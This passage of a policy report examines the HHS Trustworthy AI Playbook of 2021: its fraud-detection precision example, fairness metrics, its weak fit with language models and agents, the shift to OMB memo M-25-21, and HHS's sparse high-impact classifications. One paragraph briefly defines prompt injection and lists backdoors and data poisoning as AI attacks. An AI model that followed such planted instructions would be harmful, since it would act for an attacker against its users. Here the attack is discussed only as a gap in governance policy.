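| Total | 108,000 | 892,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 9,000 of the 108,000 flags are right, or about 8%, so investigators would look at 11 honest claims for every fraudulent one. The false alarms outnumber the real cases because there are 99 times as many honest claims as fraudulent ones. For half the flags to be right, the model could wrongly flag only about 0.9% of honest claims. The result also depends on the assumed fraud rate, and if 5% of claims were fraudulent, about 32% of the flags would be right.

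Precision is the share of flags that are right. HHS lists precision among its performance metrics elsewhere and tells teams to consider the consequences of errors, but the sample criteria include neither. They also leave out how many cases the investigators can handle, how much money each fraud involves, and what happens to an honest clinic while it waits for payment. Overall accuracy would be a poor substitute for precision, because a model that never flagged anything would classify about 99% of claims correctly, compared with about 90% for the model in the table.

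The example also shows why the choice of fairness metric matters. Suppose 1% of claims are fraudulent in one group of patients and 3% in another. If the model catches 90% of fraud and wrongly flags 10% of honest claims in both groups, it looks fair by any metric that compares those error rates. But a flag is right about 8% of the time in the first group and 22% in the second. HHS tells the team to check the detector's performance across subgroups, but the team would still have to decide which of these comparisons to use.

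### Language models and agents

The playbook, which HHS finished more than a year before ChatGPT came out, does not mention generative AI or large language models. Its example chatbot has "trained responses" that staff can check for gaps. Users can ask a general-purpose language model almost anything, and it may word its answer differently each time, so a team cannot check every response in advance.

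Much of the technical advice fits text-generating models poorly. The fairness metrics mostly compare predictions or yes-or-no decisions, which works for approving claims but not for judging a page of advice. The playbook has no specific tests for invented facts or sources. Its list of AI-specific attacks covers altered inputs, contaminated training data, hidden backdoors and theft of a model or its data, but not prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into a document or web page for the model to follow. The closest attack on the list is tricking a model into misclassifying something, and the defenses listed for it are designed for that.

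The rules for digital workers apply better to AI agents, which carry out tasks by using other software. An agent also needs a sponsor, a custodian and its own identity, so that staff can trace what it did. The main weakness is the scoring, which adds at most 10 points for acting without human review. In an example from the Federal CISO Council and GSA, software gets 10 points if it chooses a treatment and gives it to a patient without a doctor's review, and 5 if a doctor approves the treatment first. That difference is very small for what may be the most important safeguard in the process.

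Most of the management controls do not depend on the type of model. A team that buys a language model can still compare it with simpler tools, complete a privacy assessment, test it on the agency's own tasks, and retest it when the vendor releases a new version. HHS also says that a digital worker should have only the access it needs and should not combine duties that agencies normally keep separate. Under this advice, an agency would not let the same digital worker approve a claim and pay it.

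## What became of the playbook after 2021?

OCAIO meant the playbook to be a framework for later HHS policies on AI. People inside and outside the department took up its six principles. But the formal policy that followed came from the White House, and HHS did not mention the playbook in its 2025 plans for carrying out that policy.

### Who used it

The most detailed use of the playbook is in *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (TAI) for Patient-Centered Outcomes Research (PCOR)* (2023), a report from the HHS Office of the Assistant Secretary for Planning and Evaluation (ASPE). ASPE coordinates a fund for patient-centered outcomes research, which is meant to help patients and caregivers make informed decisions about care. The playbook does not explicitly cover such research, so ASPE hired NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, to work out how the principles apply to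 it.

The researchers reviewed 132 articles and other sources and interviewed 13 experts, nine of whom worked at HHS divisions. The experts thought that the six principles covered all the main ethical issues but that some were much harder to apply than others. Privacy was the easiest, because researchers have established ways to protect it. Nearly all the experts considered fairness the hardest, and several complained of a lack of guidance on how to define and measure it. The playbook's list of 17 fairness metrics does little to help with this. The experts also wanted the safe/secure principle to put more emphasis on protecting people from harm by AI, rather than on protecting the system from attack.

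ASPE also gives examples of conflicts between principles. If a model uses a cutoff score to select patients for treatment, a low cutoff improves fairness by finding more of the patients who would benefit, but it reduces safety by exposing more people to a treatment they do not need. Removing identifying details to protect privacy can also remove variables that matter for minority groups.

The report gives researchers 15 considerations. It advises them, for example, to document such tradeoffs, to include patients' representatives alongside technical experts on a steering committee, and to explicitly cover the use of data in AI models when they ask patients for consent. The advice applies only to predictive AI, and the report states that it is not an official HHS position. The report shows that one HHS office took the principles seriously, but not that any research project changed its methods.

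CMS also has an AI playbook, which is less clearly connected to the department's. According to the version history in CMS's *AI Playbook v3* (2024), the agency first published it on September 15, 2021. The HHS playbook is also dated September 2021, so CMS probably wrote its first version in parallel. CMS expanded the document into "RAI", presumably responsible AI, in October 2022 and finished a third version in May 2024. It thanked Andrés Colón and Rick Lee for their feedback on that version, as HHS had in its own playbook. At least two reviewers at CMS therefore knew the department's guidance, but this doesn't show how much of it they used.

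The University of California, San Francisco, borrowed the principles more directly, using the same headings in a one-page digest that cites the HHS playbook as its source. It improved the definition of reliability by replacing the ability to learn from humans and other systems with monitoring and updates to reduce errors. The digest is not evidence of how the university chooses or tests its AI.

Nobody appears to have published an evaluation of the playbook, so it is unclear how many HHS teams followed its steps or whether those that did ended up with better systems.

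### What the inventory shows

The best public record of AI at HHS is the annual inventory of use cases that EO 13960 requires. HHS has posted editions for fiscal years 2022 through 2025. It reported 163 use cases in 2023 and 271 in 2024, an increase of 66%. The 2025 edition lists 447, according to Government Executive (2026), 65% more than the year before and the most of any agency. NASA came second with 425.

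Only 104 of the 271 use cases in 2024 were in operation. Another 16 had been retired, and the other 151 were at earlier stages. NIH had 124 of the use cases in 2025, up from 82, but Federal News Network's *NIH expands AI pilots amid staffing reductions* (2026) described many of its projects as pilots. NIH had lost more than 4,000 employees in just over a year.

The playbook probably contributed little to this growth. HHS had made ChatGPT available to all its staff, and NIH used government-wide deals for AI products. Following the playbook closely might even have led to fewer use cases, because leaders are supposed to ask at the first review whether AI is the right tool.

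The individual entries could be better evidence than the totals. Since 2024 they have included information on data and internal governance, so a researcher could look for signs of the playbook's steps. Tracking a system over time is harder because, FedScoop reported, the 2025 edition has no unique identifier for each entry. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings researcher, still considered that edition more detailed than most agencies' inventories.

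### From suggestions to binding rules

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a broad order on AI, in October 2023. In March 2024, OMB issued memorandum M-24-10, which set binding rules for agencies' own use of AI. Agencies had to apply extra safeguards to systems that could affect people's rights or safety, and to stop using any that did not meet the requirements in time. HHS issued its plan for complying with the memorandum in September 2024.

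Four months later, President Trump returned to office and revoked Biden's order. He replaced it with Executive Order 14179, which directed agencies to remove barriers to AI innovation. OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21 on April 3, 2025.

The new rules kept more of the old approach than this suggests. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact.'* explained that OMB mostly merged two earlier labels, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting", into one, high-impact AI. A system is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. OMB presumes that certain uses qualify, including medical devices and biometric identification. Agency officials can decide that a particular system does not meet the definition, but they must track those decisions.

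M-25-21 still cites EO 13960, the order behind the playbook, and in January 2026 HHS's inventory page named that order as the source of the inventory requirement. EO 13960 has therefore outlasted Biden's AI order, which came almost three years later.

The table compares the playbook with the main requirements for high-impact AI.

| Step | Playbook (2021) | M-25-21 (2025) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
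| Testing before launch | The team tests the model against requirements that leaders approved | Required | Now mandatory |
| Assessing possible harm | Risk reviews and a score for adverse impact | An AI impact assessment | Now mandatory, in a different form |
| Monitoring | Limits on performance and a review at least once a year | Monitoring of performance and adverse impacts | Now mandatory |
| Users | Leaders check that users can understand the documentation | Agencies must train users | Goes further |
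| Appeals | A way to contest decisions "if needed" | Timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate | Stronger, but still qualified |
| Deadline | None | April 3, 2026 | New |
| Exceptions | No formal process | Waivers through the chief AI officer | New |
| Systems that fall short | Leaders may pause or retire them | The agency must stop using them until they comply | New |
| Fairness metrics | The team chooses from a list of 17 | No requirement to choose one | Dropped |
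| Lower-risk systems | The same four reviews | Exempt from the minimum practices | Dropped |

Testing and monitoring are ordinary parts of managing software, and EO 13960 had already called for regular monitoring and training, so the overlap does not mean that OMB copied HHS. The playbook gave HHS teams an early chance to practice much of what later became compulsory. Whether a team must now follow these practices depends largely on whether the department considers its system high-impact.

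### Two high-impact systems out of 447

HHS classified only two of its 447 use cases as high-impact, FedScoop found. High-impact uses made up 23% of the inventory at the Department of Homeland Security, 36% at the Justice Department and 59% at the Department of Veterans Affairs. NASA also had very few, one out of 425. But NASA does not run health programs, and OMB's presumptions of high impact cover uses that could significantly affect human health and safety. HHS decided that another 13 use cases were not high-impact even though they fell under those presumptions.

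None of the four systems that the department flagged under the Biden rules in 2024 is now listed as high-impact. One is a tool from the software company Palantir that the Office of Refugee Resettlement uses for children the government has separated from their parents. Border officials send the office information about the parents as free text, and the tool extracts the main details and checks for gaps so that staff can follow up sooner. HHS called the tool safety-impacting in 2024 but decided in 2025 that it was not high-impact, because it only extracts data and its output is not a principal basis for any significant decision.

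Under the playbook's scoring matrix, by contrast, the tool's adverse impact level would be at least "high" because it handles personal information, and HHS would strongly recommend independent testing. The playbook's rating depends on the data a system can access, while M-25-21's depends on the decisions its output supports. HHS may well be right that extracting a parent's details from a form is not a decision, but a missed detail could still delay the follow-up for a separated child. The playbook's method was more likely to catch this sort of risk.

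Another case is harder to judge. In 2024 the same office listed a tool that reviewed reports about the safety of children it had released and recommended which reports staff should handle first. A very similar entry in 2025 covers extracting data and checking that forms are complete, but doesn't mention prioritizing reports. The lower rating is reasonable if HHS removed the prioritizing function, but if it changed only the description, the tool could still affect how quickly someone checks on a child in danger.

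HHS also plans a generative AI tool that would "do the first cut at scoring" essays from applicants for nursing and health service scholarships. HHS flagged this use in 2024 but did not list it as even presumptively high-impact in 2025. That seems hard to defend if a low first score could end someone's application, though it would be easier to defend if a person fully reviewed every essay.

Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told FedScoop that HHS might be reading the definition opportunistically to avoid the safeguards. Anex-Ries also objected that the published justifications were only two sentences long. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union complained more generally that agencies do not publish their full analyses, so outsiders cannot check them. HHS did not answer FedScoop's questions. FedScoop said it was unclear whether the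 department had misclassified anything.

HHS listed both of the systems it labeled high-impact as not yet deployed. One would verify the identity of adults who apply to care for unaccompanied children. The other is a CMS identity-checking tool called iVeri-Fi, although its entry also records that a contractor began using it in 2024. With only two systems in the category, the April 2026 deadline can't have forced HHS to switch off many.

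### The department's plans of 2025

HHS set out how it would meet the new rules in its *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025) and in a new AI strategy, which HHS (2025) announced on December 4. Both documents are dated September 30, 2025, and neither mentions the Trustworthy AI Playbook.

The strategy does name the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as a model for the department's internal guidance on risk. NIST published that framework in 2023, more than a year after HHS finished its playbook. HHS also calls the new document "version 1.0 of the HHS AI Strategy", although it had published an AI strategy in January 2021. HHS may simply have wanted a fresh start, but the effect is to hide its earlier work on AI policy.

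The compliance plan is clearer than the playbook about who makes decisions. The deputy secretary leads an AI Governance Board of division leaders, which meets at least twice a year and oversees all major decisions on AI. For each high-impact system that does not yet meet the rules, the chief AI officer works with other officials to decide whether to grant a waiver, pause the system or halt it entirely. But HHS had not yet written its waiver procedure and gave itself until the end of fiscal 2026 to do so, almost six months after the deadline for the safeguards.

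In the plan, HHS expected some systems to need better documentation or more testing before April 2026, and it said it might ask vendors to provide these "voluntarily". An agency that had followed the playbook's advice on contracts would already have a contractual right to design documents and test results. The new strategy adopts part of this advice for future purchases. HHS will "strongly encourage" vendors to make their models transparent and auditable, and its contracts will bar them from training separate models on HHS data without explicit consent.

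Two other gaps from 2021 remained four years later. Mek had wanted the playbook to include a maturity model, and HHS was still developing one, now because OMB required a way to assess maturity. HHS was also working on a policy for generative AI.

The plan may also help explain why the playbook has faded. HHS wrote that its Office of the Chief Information Officer was reviewing and consolidating all IT policies and guidance, partly to get rid of "burdensome and unmandated directives". The playbook calls for four reviews that no law specifically requires, so it would be an obvious candidate for removal. But HHS did not name the documents it intended to drop.

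### Its status in late 2026

HHS does not appear to have formally withdrawn the playbook or issued a new edition, but it no longer presents the playbook as current guidance. The department's main AI page did not mention it in December 2025, and the strategy page, last reviewed on October 22, 2026, offers only the strategy and compliance plan from 2025. HHS may still host the playbook at its old address.

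The page's title, "HHS Super Intelligence Strategy & Implementation", may also surprise readers. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that President Trump ordered agencies in September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". The HHS page changed only in wording, and the strategy it links to is still called the HHS AI Strategy.

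A project manager could still use the playbook as a checklist, especially for systems not classified as high-impact. For a high-impact system, the manager would also need to meet M-25-21's specific requirements or obtain a waiver.

OCAIO still exists, but HHS has moved it twice. In July 2024 the department transferred the chief AI officer's role from its administrative branch, which includes the Office of the Chief Information Officer, to the Office of the National Coordinator for Health IT. Meghan Dierks then became chief AI officer, according to FedScoop's *HHS names three officials to lead AI, technology and data portfolios*. On March 31, 2026, HHS (2026) put the office back under the chief information officer, where it had been when it wrote the playbook. Clark Minor was already both chief information officer and acting chief AI officer by September 2025. When HHS announced the 2026 move,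 it described the chief AI officer's area as "responsible, trustworthy artificial intelligence", which is close to the language of 2021.

Minor left soon after the reorganization. By late July 2026, HHS's *OCIO Leadership* (2026) listed David Hong as acting chief information officer. FedScoop's *Clark Minor out as Health and Human Services' IT chief* reported that Minor would remain as an adviser during the transition but did not name a new chief AI officer. An office under Hong is therefore responsible for trustworthy AI at HHS, but it is not publicly clear who leads that office.
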